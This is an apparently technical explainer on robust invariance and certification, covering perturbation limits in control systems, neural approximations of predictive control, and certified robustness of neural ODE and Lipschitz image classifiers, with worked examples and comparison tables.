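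The largest tolerable perturbation in this example is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and enlarging C would not raise it. The limit is below the control's maximum of 1 because the controller has to act without information about the current perturbation, and the system multiplies the perturbation's effect by 1.2 before the next correction.

Trodden and colleagues derive explicit formulas of this kind for linear systems with several state variables. If the system has a real eigenvalue λ > 1, they compare the reach of the control and the perturbation along the corresponding left eigenvector. No controller works if the control's reach divided by λ is smaller than the perturbation's reach in both directions, provided C is large enough for the formula to apply. In one example, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.5, and the control can take values from −0.5 to 1. Their formulas show that no controller works if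 the perturbation's entries can exceed about 0.29.

A perturbation can force the system out of C by continually pushing the eigenvector component of the state away from zero, and it can be chosen without knowing the control. For stable eigenvalues, the size of C also matters, because the dynamics help bring the state back. For complex eigenvalues of modulus 1, the perturbation size at which control becomes impossible shrinks to zero as the control becomes weaker. This agrees with the frictionless spring, which has no control and no bounded robustly invariant set for any ε > 0.

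When perturbations can vary freely, robust invariance is a reasonable requirement even if no set can satisfy it, because by the safety argument no other method could guarantee safety either. The engineer then has to use a stronger actuator, measure the parameters more accurately, relax the constraints or accept a weaker guarantee. Trodden and colleagues present their formulas partly as a tool for specifying actuators and sensors. When the parameter errors are constant, the absence of a robustly invariant set is less conclusive, because parameter-dependent sets may still give a guarantee.

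For nonlinear systems, the recursion's sets quickly become too complicated to represent exactly. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) approximates the maximal set from inside and outside by unions of boxes. Its models combine known equations with a neural network that corrects them. For each box, the algorithm looks for a single control that takes every state in the box into the candidate set.

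Testing every possible control is infeasible, so Ye and colleagues bound the next state above and below by linear functions of the control. These bounds divide the possible controls into finitely many regions. The test gives the same result throughout each region, so checking one control per region is enough. The algorithm marks each box as inside the maximal set, outside it or undecided, and tries to reduce the undecided part.

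Ye and colleagues' model has no perturbation term, so the resulting sets are not robust. If the range of next states were widened by the largest effect of δ, the same test would give a robust inner approximation.

### When the bound misdescribes the error

As with the segway's constants, a norm bound can include combinations of errors that no real machine could have. Suppose a mass m enters the equation dz/dt = (1 − z)/m. This is dz/dt = b − az with a and b both equal to 1/m. If a wrong mass changes both constants by 2%, the state still comes to rest at 1, and every interval centred on 1 is invariant. If an engineer instead allows independent errors of 2% in a and b, the resting point can lie anywhere from 0.961 to 1.041. An interval centred on 1 is then robustly invariant only if it extends at least 0.041 on each side.

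This is a weakness of the error model, not of robust invariance. The safety argument doesn't use a norm and assumes only that the same perturbations are possible at every moment. Trodden and colleagues, for example, allow any closed, bounded and convex set with zero in its interior. An error model that leaves out real effects is more dangerous than one that allows too many. If a motor responds with an unmodelled delay, increasing ε for the masses and lengths helps only if some allowed δ reproduces the effect of the delay.

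Another objection is that the worst case may be extremely unlikely. Suppose a random gust acts on the frictionless weight during each half-swing, with δ equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, and C requires |z₁| ≤ 1. The worst sequence of gusts breaks the constraint on the sixth half-swing. Random gusts take 36 half-swings on average to break it, and they do so within the first ten in only 13% of runs. For a short run, the probability of breaking the constraint may therefore be far more informative than the worst case.

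Over unlimited time, however, the random gusts break the constraint with probability 1. The same is true of any system whose chance of leaving C within a given period is at least some fixed p > 0 from every state in C. Its chance of staying in C for n periods is at most (1 − p)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

Probabilities also mean something different for parameter errors. If a controller is safe for 99% of the possible parameter values, particular machines with the remaining 1% of values may fail every time they are used in the same way.

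A safety argument can include sensor noise as another perturbation, as long as the controller is fixed. In the system z_{k+1} = 1.2z_k + u_k + δ_k with ε = 0.5, the controller u = −1.2z makes the next state equal to δ_k and keeps the system in [−0.5, 0.5]. If the sensor reads z + v with |v| ≤ 0.1, the next state is δ_k − 1.2v, so the robustly invariant interval grows to [−0.62, 0.62]. The control stays within its limit of 1.

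Sensor noise makes it harder to determine whether a suitable controller exists. Trodden and colleagues assume exact state measurements, and Bertsekas's argument also relies on them, because the control is chosen separately for each state. With a noisy sensor, two different states can give the same reading, and a controller without memory must then apply the same control in both. A controller with memory can reduce this ambiguity by combining several readings into an estimate of the state, but the invariant set must then be defined over the state and the estimate together.

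### Robust invariance in predictive control

Model predictive control relies on robust invariance. At each time step, the controller plans N steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem with the constraints built in. It applies only the first control of the plan, measures the new state and plans again. If a perturbation takes the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints, the controller has no control to apply. The set of states with a feasible plan therefore has to be robustly invariant.

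Repeated optimisation can be too slow for small embedded computers. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a neural network to reproduce the predictive controller. They require its output to stay within ε of the original control and treat the difference as a perturbation of the control. If the next state has Lipschitz constant L_u in the control, this error moves the next state by at most L_uε. The predictive controller then only has to be robust to perturbations of that size.

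To make it robust, Alsmeier and colleagues plan with constraints stricter than the real ones. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L in the state, with L ≠ 1, the real state can differ from the prediction after n steps by at most

L_uε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

The plan must therefore stay at least this far from the boundary of C. With L = 1.2 and L_uε = 0.1, the distance is 0.74 after five steps, 2.6 after ten and 18.7 after twenty. The bound grows so quickly because it leaves out the controller's later corrections. Alsmeier and colleagues note that, in extreme cases, a long horizon can leave no feasible plan.

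The plan must also end in a terminal set, where a simpler controller could take over. Without a perturbation, this controller moves every state with V ≤ α into the smaller set {V ≤ α_v} in one step. A perturbation of size L_uε can increase V by at most L_V L_uε, so the larger set is robustly invariant if α − α_v is at least that much. This gap serves the same purpose as the margin ε L_V L_f in the margin condition. Alsmeier and colleagues require a gap L^(N−1) times as large, because the dynamics can magnify a perturbation at the start of the plan by that factor before the plan ends. Under this and their other assumptions, the set of states with a feasible plan is robustly invariant.

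The neural controller inherits this guarantee only if its error stays below ε. Earlier work tested the network on samples and used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that the error is too large, but this does not rule out failures. Alsmeier and colleagues instead combine Lipschitz bounds with a condition on how densely the training data cover the states. If the network matches the original controller at every training point and every state lies within a distance r of a training point, the error is at most r times the sum of the two controllers' Lipschitz constants.

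Such coverage can require a lot of data. If the two constants sum to 10 and ε is 0.1, every state has to lie within 0.01 of a training point. In four dimensions, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, a grid this fine has 50⁴, or 6.25 million, points per unit of volume. Alsmeier and colleagues test their method in simulation on a chemical reactor with four state variables, and report that the network reproduces the original controller's behaviour with less computation during operation.

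Robust invariance is again sufficient but not necessary. After training, the approximation error is a fixed function of the state, not an unknown perturbation, so one could test the finished system for ordinary invariance. Requiring robustness from the start lets the engineer establish the guarantee before training a network, and the guarantee covers any network with an error below ε.

The guarantee does not automatically cover wrong physical parameters, because the network's error can use up the whole allowance L_uε. If a wrong mass can move the next state by another 0.05, the engineer has to add 0.05 to the allowance and tighten the constraints further.

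## Why classification of perturbed inputs can use robust invariance

In an image classifier, the error may be in the input image rather than in physical parameters such as masses or lengths. A sensor may add noise, or an attacker may change a few pixels. In the classifier of Huang and colleagues, the image enters the dynamics as the input x, so if a suitable set is robustly invariant, the perturbation cannot change the label.

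### A state made of scores

The state z consists of n class scores that are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can be read as class probabilities. The set of all such states is the probability simplex. With three classes it is a triangle, and each corner represents complete confidence in one class. The common starting state, z₀ = (1/n, …, 1/n), is the centre of the simplex.

A network first proposes a velocity

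f̂(z, x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁z + g(x)) + b₂) + b₃,

where σ sets negative entries to zero and g is a seven-layer network that processes the image. The matrices W are orthogonal, which means that they preserve the length of every vector.

On its own, f̂ would soon carry the scores off the simplex. A projection layer therefore replaces it with the closest vector f that satisfies

f₁ + … + f_n = 0 and f_i ≥ −α(z_i) for every i.

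These conditions keep the scores non-negative and their sum at 1. The solution has a simple form,

f_i = max(f̂_i + λ, −α(z_i)),

where the layer finds the number λ that makes the sum zero by binary search. Huang and colleagues choose α(z) = 100(e^(0.02z) − 1), which is close to 2z.

Suppose there are three classes, the state is at the centre, and the network outputs (2, 0.5, −1). At a score of 1/3, the lower limit −α(z_i) is −0.67. Subtracting the average, 0.5, would give (1.5, 0, −1.5), whose third entry is below the limit. The layer sets the third entry to −0.67 and shifts the other two equally, so the result is (1.08, −0.42, −0.67).

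The two conditions do not depend on the image, so the simplex is robustly invariant for any ε. Huang and colleagues need this invariance because the boundary between classes would otherwise extend to infinity, and finitely many sampled points could not cover it.

The projection also does not amplify image noise, because projecting two vectors onto the same convex set never moves them further apart. The layers before it do not amplify differences either, so the Lipschitz constant of f in the input is L_f = 1. This reasoning does not extend to changes in the state, because the limits −α(z_i) depend on z. When a score's velocity is at its limit, a change in the score changes the velocity by about twice as much. The constant 1 that Huang and colleagues also give for the state therefore holds only before the projection.

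### The region for each class

The region S_y contains all states in which class y scores at least as high as every other class. Huang and colleagues describe it with the function

V_y(z) = 1 − (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i).

V_y is 0 when class y has the whole score, 1 when y ties for the highest score, and more than 1 when another class scores higher. S_y is therefore the part of the simplex where V_y ≤ 1. For z = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), V₁ is 0.8 and V₂ is 1.2, so the state lies in S₁ but not in S₂. With three classes, the simplex is a triangle, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ divide it into three kites that meet at the centre.

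The margin theorem needs the Lipschitz constant of V_y. Its gradient has the entry −1 for class y, 1 for the strongest rival and 0 elsewhere, so L_V = √2. (If several rivals tie, V_y has a kink and no gradient, and the condition must hold for each of them separately.) With L_f = 1 and ε = 0.141, the required margin is

ε L_V L_f = 0.141 × 1.414 × 1 ≈ 0.20.

For the clean image, V_y must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.20 at every boundary point. This means the velocity component f_y must exceed f_i by at least 0.20 for every rival i that ties with y.

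The projection allows much faster rates. If every other class decreases at its maximum allowed rate, class y increases by the total they lose, and V_y decreases at a rate of about 2 everywhere on the boundary. The margin for image noise uses only a tenth of this rate, so the rest can cover the variation of f between sampled boundary points.

### From invariance to the label

Suppose S_y is robustly invariant for an image x with correct label y. The starting state z₀ lies in S_y for every perturbation, because z₀ does not depend on the image. The state therefore stays in S_y for every allowed δ, and at the final time T no class scores higher than y.

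Robust invariance does not quite settle the label, because z₀ is a tie between all n classes and lies in every region. If f were zero everywhere, all n regions would be robustly invariant, but the state would stay at z₀ and the classes would remain tied. The margin theorem leaves a similar gap because it guarantees only that V_y does not rise. A perturbation of norm exactly ε might make the rate of change of V_y zero at z₀ and preserve a tie.

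Suppose the inequality is strict, so that f_y(z, x + δ) > f_i(z, x + δ) at every boundary point for every rival i that ties with y. Then the score of y rises faster than all the others at z₀, so y takes the lead immediately. If a rival later caught up, the difference between the two scores would fall to zero, so its rate of change at that moment could not be positive. But the state would then be on the boundary, where the inequality makes this rate positive. Class y therefore leads at every time after the start, and T can have any positive value.

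The margin condition already gives a strict inequality for perturbations smaller than ε, since then

f_y(z, x + δ) − f_i(z, x + δ) ≥ √2(ε − ‖δ‖) > 0.

The gap thus affects only perturbations of norm exactly ε, and any extra margin removes it.

The correct label of a new image is unknown, but one can still check the region for the predicted label. A certificate then proves that every perturbed version of the image receives the same prediction, though not that the prediction is correct.

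### Is invariance necessary?

With two classes, the simplex is a line segment, and the boundary between the two regions is its midpoint, where every image starts. A state that moves along a line under a fixed velocity field cannot reverse direction, so the classifier outputs class y exactly when the score for y rises at the start.

With three or more classes, a trajectory can leave the correct region and come back. Suppose that for some image the scores follow

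dz₁/dt = 0.5 − z₁, dz₂/dt = 2 − 5z₂, dz₃/dt = −dz₁/dt − dz₂/dt.

From the centre, z₂ rises twice as fast as z₁ at first, so the state leaves S₁. But z₂ levels off at 0.4, while z₁ continues towards 0.5 and overtakes z₂ at about t = 0.44. At T = 1 the scores are about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16. Class 1 has the highest score, and small enough perturbations cannot change this, even though S₁ is not invariant.

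The condition also covers boundary states that the trajectory never visits. When the inequality is strict, these are all the boundary states except z₀.

The label requires only that every state reachable from z₀ at time T lies strictly inside S_y. But those states are hard to compute. Huang and colleagues note that earlier methods for reachable sets work only for neural ODEs that are linear or have few dimensions. Invariance is a stronger requirement but easier to check.

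### When the image is the starting state

In a standard neural ODE, where z(0) = Ax + b, noise moves the starting point by up to ‖A‖ε. Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The noise does not change the dynamics, so S_y needs only ordinary invariance, which is checked once per class rather than once per image. The proof must also show that every perturbed starting point lies in S_y.

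The distance from a state to the plane where classes y and i tie is (z_y − z_i)/√2. Every perturbed start therefore lies in S_y if y leads every rival by at least √2‖A‖ε at the unperturbed start. With ‖A‖ = 1 and ε = 0.141, this threshold is again about 0.20.

If this holds, however, the linear map Ax + b already classifies every perturbed image correctly, and the differential equation adds nothing, because invariance can only preserve a correct label. The design of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from a tie, which the strict inequality breaks in favour of y.

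A useful proof for the standard design has to show that trajectories enter S_y from outside before time T. Contraction can help, because if the system contracts at rate c, noise of size ‖A‖ε at the start shrinks to at most e^(−cT)‖A‖ε at time T. With c = 1 and T = 2, a final lead of 0.027 is enough. But contraction also draws images of different classes together, which makes large final leads harder to achieve.

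### Lipschitz margins without dynamics

An ordinary network can have a certificate of the same kind. Let F map an image to n scores and have Lipschitz constant L, and let

M = F_y(x) − max_{i≠y} F_i(x)

be the lead of the correct class. The difference F_y − F_i is the inner product of F with a vector that has entries 1 and −1 and length √2. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √2L, and

F_y(x + δ) − F_i(x + δ) ≥ M − √2L‖δ‖.

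The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ < M/(√2L). Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this radius to certify their networks in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Computing it takes a single pass through the network. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not enlarge the radius, because M and L both grow tenfold.

A small valid L is hard to find, because the product of the layers' norms can be far too large. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, together they leave the input unchanged. The true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 4, so the certified radius is a quarter of what the true constant would give. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) explains that orthogonal layers can keep the bound tight.

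Lai and colleagues build each such layer from an unrestricted matrix V (not the Lyapunov function) through the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V has one column, W is a mirror reflection, which preserves lengths exactly. Hu and colleagues instead start with an orthogonal matrix and apply a small rotation at each training step. They approximate the rotations to save time, so errors build up. To correct these, they replace the matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data. Such corrections matter because the certificate assumes a constant of exactly 1. If each of 32 layers stretched lengths by 0.1%, the true radius could be 3% smaller than the certified one.

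### The same certificate at a single point

At the starting state, the margin condition for robust invariance requires

f_y(z₀, x) − f_i(z₀, x) ≥ √2ε for every rival i.

Because z₀ is the same for every image, f(z₀, x) is an ordinary network that maps x to n numbers and has Lipschitz constant at most 1. The inequality is the Lipschitz margin test for that network.

One could therefore drop the differential equation, evaluate f once at z₀ and choose the class whose score rises fastest. On every image that robust invariance certifies, this simpler classifier gives the same label with at least the same certified radius. It may also certify images for which the condition holds at z₀ but fails elsewhere on the boundary. The same is true if bound propagation replaces the Lipschitz constants, because any proof that covers the whole boundary also covers z₀.

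For a fixed network f, robust invariance thus cannot certify more images than a single evaluation of f can. It gives a stronger guarantee, since the label would stay the same even if an error moved the scores to another point inside S_y during the computation, but such errors are rarely a concern when software classifies a still image. Training over the whole boundary might produce a better f than training at z₀ alone, but this would have to be tested experimentally.

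### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Published results on CIFAR-10 show no such advantage. Researchers usually test Lipschitz networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.1412, almost the same as the 0.141 that Huang and colleagues use. The table compares Huang and colleagues' neural ODE, FI-ODE, with three networks that have no dynamics: an earlier one by Trockman and Kolter (2021), BRONet by Lai and colleagues, and LipNeXt by Hu and colleagues. The networks in the last two rows were trained with extra images from a generative model.

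| Classifier | Extra images | Accuracy without noise | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FI-ODE | no | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Trockman and Kolter | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |

The second row is the most informative comparison because Huang and colleagues take their orthogonal layers from Trockman and Kolter. The older network is less accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy is 19 percentage points higher. Its accuracy falls 13 points from clean to certified, while FI-ODE's falls 36. We would expect this difference if many images pass the test at z₀ but fail it elsewhere on the boundary. But the two networks also differ in size and training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the dynamics.

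Activation functions may explain part of the gap to the newer networks. Huang and colleagues use the ordinary rectifier σ, which discards negative values and so loses some differences between images. Lai and colleagues report that Lipschitz networks work better with activations that preserve gradient lengths, such as one that sorts pairs of values instead of discarding any.

Smaller differences in the table deserve caution. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All reached about 99.4% accuracy. At one perturbation size, a leading verifier certified 54% of the test images on average, but the standard deviation across networks was 28.9 percentage points. They list the papers on BRONet and LipNeXt among eleven that report no confidence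 intervals.

Their result may not carry over directly, since they used the ℓ∞ norm and ordinary training without a Lipschitz limit, but it does make LipNeXt's 2.6-point lead over BRONet without extra images hard to interpret. The gap between FI-ODE and the best networks is much larger, and every network without dynamics in the table scores higher than FI-ODE.

Researchers have also applied Lipschitz networks to harder data, such as ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 41.2% on it at the same radius, with a network of two billion parameters. Robust invariance would be hard to certify on ImageNet, because the boundary of S_y gains a dimension with each additional class.

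### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. The method needs neither dynamics nor a Lipschitz constant. Its certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the underlying network.

Let p > 1/2 be the probability that a noisy copy receives label y, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a given p, the most fragile classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the image by δ then lowers the probability of y from p to

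Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so the vote cannot change within that radius. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.141 requires p to be at least 0.714.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive label y, then p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 10,000 copies all receive label y, the radius increases only to 0.80.

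Hu and colleagues object that such a certificate can be false, usually with a probability below 0.1%, and that computing it takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image. Most published evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images. That probability of error is small compared with the 18% of CIFAR-10 images for which the best network in the table has no correct certified label. For most uses, the amount of computation is probably the greater drawback.

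### Changing the network to satisfy a specification

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) use invariance in neural ODEs differently in *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs*. They start with a specification h(z) ≥ 0, such as a minimum distance from an obstacle, and adjust the network's parameters or inputs while it runs so that the barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −α(h) always holds.

If the last layer is linear, f depends linearly on that layer's weights. At each state, the barrier inequality is then a linear constraint on the weights, and a small optimisation problem can find weights that satisfy it. Suppose the state is a single number with dz/dt = w, the trained weight is w = 0.5, and the specification is h = 1 − z² with α(h) = h. For positive z the constraint is

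w ≤ (1 − z²)/(2z).

The trained weight satisfies this until z reaches 0.62. At z = 0.9, w can be at most 0.106, and this limit falls to zero as z approaches 1, so the state never passes 1.

Weights in earlier layers affect f nonlinearly, which makes the constraint hard to solve. Xiao and colleagues therefore let these weights change over time according to a linear differential equation with its own control. Differentiating h a second time gives a constraint that is linear in this control. The adjustable weights must be able to influence every component of the output, or the method may fail to enforce the specification.

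Xiao and colleagues test the approach on tasks such as modeling physical systems and avoiding collisions in autonomous vehicles, where the designer knows the specification before the network runs. In classification, the set S_y depends on the correct label, which the network is supposed to find. If the method enforced S_y for a label chosen in advance, the network would return that label for any image. Huang and colleagues' projection layer also corrects the network as it runs, but it enforces only the simplex, which is the same for every label.

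### A statistical guarantee for new images

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE with Learning-Based Barrier Function*, train a neural ODE for classification with barrier functions and use a "wait-and-judge" scenario approach to derive a guarantee about its robustness to attacks on new data. Methods of this kind treat each training example as a constraint, solve the problem, and then count how many constraints determined the solution. If only a few did, a new example from the same source is unlikely to violate the requirement, and the theory bounds that probability.

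In a simpler case, if a finished classifier is robust on all 1,000 independent test images, then with 99.9% confidence it fails to be robust on at most 0.7% of images from the same source. The scenario approach gives a similar bound from the training data, so it has to account for that data having shaped the classifier.

Scenario bounds and randomised smoothing are both probabilistic, but for different reasons. A smoothing guarantee covers one image, and may be false because the added noise was unrepresentative. A scenario bound limits the share of new images on which the classifier fails, but does not identify those images. It also assumes that new images come from the same source as the training data, so it may not hold for photographs taken with a different lens or at night.

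## Proving the condition over the whole boundary

Algebra is enough to check the boundary test in the small examples so far. For a segway with a neural controller, the boundary is a curved surface with infinitely many points, and eleven constants can vary at each point. A computer can evaluate only finitely many cases, so a proof has to extend each evaluation to a region around it, and the regions must cover the whole boundary.

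### A grid that comes near every boundary point

Huang and colleagues cover the boundary with small boxes. For an ellipsoid with V = zᵀPz ≤ c in n dimensions, they first lay a uniform grid with spacing r over the whole space. The grid point g nearest to a boundary state differs from it by at most r/2 in each coordinate, so it is at most √n r/2 away. Over that distance √V changes by at most √λ times the distance, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. Therefore

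√c − ½√(nλ) r ≤ √V(g) ≤ √c + ½√(nλ) r.

They keep only the grid points in this thin shell. Every boundary state is then within r/2 of a kept point in every coordinate, so boxes of width r centered on the kept points cover the boundary.

For the unit disc with r = 0.1, the shell contains about 90 grid points, all between 0.93 and 1.07 from the origin. Halving r doubles that number. In n dimensions, halving r multiplies the number of points by about 2^(n−1), so the method suits systems with few state variables.

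The theorem requires r to be at most √(c/λ), which is small enough in up to four dimensions but not in five. The published lower limit on V is the square of the left-hand side above, so it is positive even when the left-hand side is negative. On the unit sphere in five dimensions with r = 1, the origin is the only grid point within r/2, in every coordinate, of the state whose coordinates are all 0.447, and the formula discards the origin. Requiring r ≤ 2√(c/(nλ)) fixes the error, which does not affect the segway because it has only three state variables.

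For the image classifier, the boundary of S_y contains the score lists in which class y ties for the highest score. Huang and colleagues sample all such lists whose entries are multiples of 1/N. They prove that every list on the boundary is within 1/N of a sample in every coordinate if N is even and does not leave remainder 1 when divided by n, the number of classes.

With three classes and N = 6, the samples for class 1 are (3, 3, 0)/6, (3, 0, 3)/6 and (2, 2, 2)/6. The boundary consists of two line segments from the centre of the triangle to the midpoints of two edges, and every point on them is within 1/6 of some sample in every coordinate. N = 4 does not satisfy the remainder condition, and its only samples are the two edge midpoints. Every image starts at the centre, which differs from each of these samples by 1/3 in one coordinate.

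The proof multiplies a boundary state by N and rounds each entry up or down so that the total stays at N. Rounding can break the tie by one unit if the entry for y goes up and its rival's goes down. These two entries then have an odd sum, and since N is even, some other class must have at least one unit. Moving one unit between classes restores the tie. The remainder condition excludes the one case where no such move exists.

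### From sampled points to their neighbourhoods

The next step is to prove the inequality throughout each box. The disc under dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −4z₂ + δ, which is robustly invariant up to ε = √12 ≈ 3.46, shows what this costs. There V changes at the rate

−2z₁² − 8z₂² + 2z₂δ.

The boundary point that tolerates the smallest perturbation is near (0.82, 0.58). We can check a box that extends 0.05 from this point in each direction by bounding the three terms separately. For ε = 2, the rate is at most −0.89 everywhere in the box, so the box passes. For ε = 3.4, the upper bound is +0.87, so the box fails even though the disc is invariant. To pass at this ε, the box has to shrink until it extends just under 0.004 in each direction. A proof for ε close to the true limit therefore needs a much finer grid.

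Huang and colleagues bound the neighbourhoods in two ways, one of which uses Lipschitz constants and can be applied in classification. With ten classes, a boundary state is at most √10/N from its nearest sample. If the velocity has Lipschitz constant 1 in the state, the difference f_y − f_i changes by at most √2 times this distance. With the margin of 0.20 for image noise added, the difference at each sample must be at least 0.42 for N = 20, 0.35 for N = 30 and 0.31 for N = 40.

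The alternative, CROWN, bounds each activation function with one straight line above it and one below, valid over the range of inputs the function can receive. For the rectifier σ(a) with a between −1 and 1, the upper line is (a + 1)/2 and the lower line is 0. The resulting bounds are linear functions of the network's input, so terms can cancel. If z lies between 0.9 and 1.1, plain interval arithmetic misses the cancellation in z − 2z and gives a range of −1.3 to −0.7, while simplifying the expression to −z gives the exact range, −1.1 to −0.9.

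CROWN could not handle the projection layer that keeps the scores on the simplex, so Huang and colleagues derived bounds for it. Each velocity f_i rises with the network's proposal for class i and with the scores of the other classes. It falls with the score z_i and with the proposals for the other classes. Over a box of proposals and scores, f_i is therefore largest at one known corner and smallest at the opposite corner, so running the projection twice per class gives both values.

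| Method on CIFAR-10 | N | Boundary samples | Time | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | 20 | 367,000 | 1.03 s | 0% |
| Lipschitz | 30 | 5.5 million | 1.37 s | 27.40% |
| Lipschitz | 40 | 41.3 million | 2.8 s | 33.46% |
| CROWN | 40 | 41.3 million | 240 s | 42.27% |

Huang and colleagues do not say whether these times are per image. They probably are, since otherwise the network would have to evaluate 41 million states for each of 10,000 test images in a total of 2.8 seconds. At 240 seconds per image, CROWN would need about 28 days for the full test set on one graphics processor.

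The Lipschitz results also have a gap, because the Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state holds only before the projection. The velocity can therefore change more between a sample and a nearby boundary state than the proof allows. The CROWN figure is more reliable because it does not depend on this constant.

### What perturbations add to the cost

Huang and colleagues certify the segway's ellipsoid in 3.1 seconds when there are no perturbations, using a grid spacing of 0.01 in all three state variables. Certification takes 3,285 seconds, about a thousand times as long, when the eleven constants can have errors of up to 2%.

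The boxes now have to cover the possible constants as well as the states. Dividing the range of every constant into four would give 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, parameter boxes for each state box. Huang and colleagues avoid this by dividing only the ranges of the four constants that need it, since a single interval spanning the full ±2% is enough for each of the other seven. From the spacings they report, this gives 128 parameter boxes per state box in a first pass. That pass also halves the state spacing to 0.005.

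In a second pass, they return to the states that failed, halve the state spacing again and use about 1,024 parameter boxes. Most of the additional divisions are for the largest constant, 234.5, where a 2% error is largest in absolute terms, and they split its range into sixteen parts.

### One bound for each face

Harapanahalli and Coogan replace the many small boxes with a few large regions. If S is a box in n dimensions, it has 2n flat faces. Robust invariance only requires that dz_i/dt not be positive on the upper face for each z_i and not be negative on the lower face. For each face, the method computes one bound on dz_i/dt over the whole face and all allowed disturbances, using linear bounds on the neural controller from CROWN. If all 2n bounds satisfy these sign conditions, S is robustly invariant.

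Harapanahalli and Coogan describe this as a check at a single point. They join the lowest and highest corners of the box into one list of 2n numbers and define a larger "embedding" system for such lists. The system's velocity at that list consists of the 2n face bounds, so evaluating it once checks every face.

The corner argument showed that no box around the origin is invariant for a mass driven by a force, so the method has to handle other polytopes (sets with flat faces). It describes a polytope by a matrix H and limits on the entries of y = Hz. Each row of H gives one coordinate of y, so the limits define a higher-dimensional box, and the polytope corresponds to the points in that box that equal Hz for some state z.

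Their example is the mass with dz₁/dt = z₂ and dz₂/dt = −2z₁ − 3z₂. They limit three quantities:

|z₁| ≤ 1, |z₂| ≤ 1, |z₁ + z₂| ≤ 1.

The third constraint cuts two corners off the square, including (1, 1), where the mass would move straight out. The faces can be checked by hand:

| Face | What the other constraints imply | Rate of the limited quantity |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1 | z₂ is between −1 and 0 | z₂, at most 0 |
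| z₂ = 1 | z₁ is between −1 and 0 | −2z₁ − 3, at most −1 |
| z₁ + z₂ = 1 | z₁ and z₂ are between 0 and 1 | −2(z₁ + z₂) = −2 |

The three opposite faces pass the test by symmetry, so the hexagon is invariant. The middle column is essential because, without the third constraint, z₂ could be as high as 1 on the first face and the test would fail. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore use the fact that y₃ must equal y₁ + y₂ to shrink the ranges on each face before they bound the velocity.

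The hexagon covers 75% of the square, compared with 11% for the earlier parallelogram under the same controller. It also tolerates an unknown force of up to ε = 1 instead of 1/3, since the force adds at most ε to the second and third rates and nothing to the first. But it requires a stronger actuator, because the controller uses forces of up to 3 instead of 1.67.

The published calculation gives an upper bound of −4/3 for the rate on the third face, where the exact rate is −2. The gap comes from how the method recovers z from y. Since y has three entries and z only two, many formulas recover the same state but give different interval bounds. The paper uses the pseudoinverse, a standard choice, which makes the third rate −2(y₁ + y₂ + 2y₃)/3. With y₃ = 1 and the other entries between 0 and 1, its upper bound is −4/3. Recovering the state as z₁ = y₃ − y₂ and z₂ = y₂ instead makes the rate −2y₃,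 which gives the exact value of −2. Harapanahalli and Coogan learn the formula during training along with the network's weights, and report that this is crucial in practice.

The check takes little compute, so it can run at every training step. The loss penalises every face bound with the wrong sign, and training stops once all the bounds have the right sign.

### The two segway results

For the segway, Harapanahalli and Coogan use a polytope with six faces and divide the range of each of the eleven constants in half. This gives 2,048 parameter boxes, which a graphics processor handles in parallel. The whole procedure takes 150 seconds, of which 139 are a one-off compilation and 11 are training with the certificate included. For the method of Huang and colleagues, they list 2,758 seconds. (Huang and colleagues themselves report 3,285 seconds for certification and 97 for training, on a different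 computer.)

The faster method certifies a much smaller set, with a volume of 0.00152 against 0.158 for the ellipsoid. In three dimensions, this 104-fold difference in volume corresponds to a roughly 4.7-fold difference in width. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that the reason is the shape of their polytope, which they fix before training, while Huang and colleagues adjust the matrix P as they train. Large faces may also contribute, since bounds on a neural network usually loosen as the input range widens.

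The two papers print different equations for the same segway model, which both take from Gurriet and colleagues (2018). In both papers, the denominator of the forward acceleration is cos φ − 24.7, where φ is the tilt. For the tilt acceleration, Huang and colleagues print the same denominator, but Harapanahalli and Coogan print cos² φ − 24.7. In a rigid-body model, both accelerations come from solving the same pair of linear equations, so one would expect cos² φ in both denominators. At least one of these terms may be a misprint.

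The two denominators differ too little to explain the gap in volume. They agree when the segway is upright and differ by 0.005 at a tilt of 0.1 radians. The largest possible difference is 0.25, at 60 degrees, about 1% of the total.

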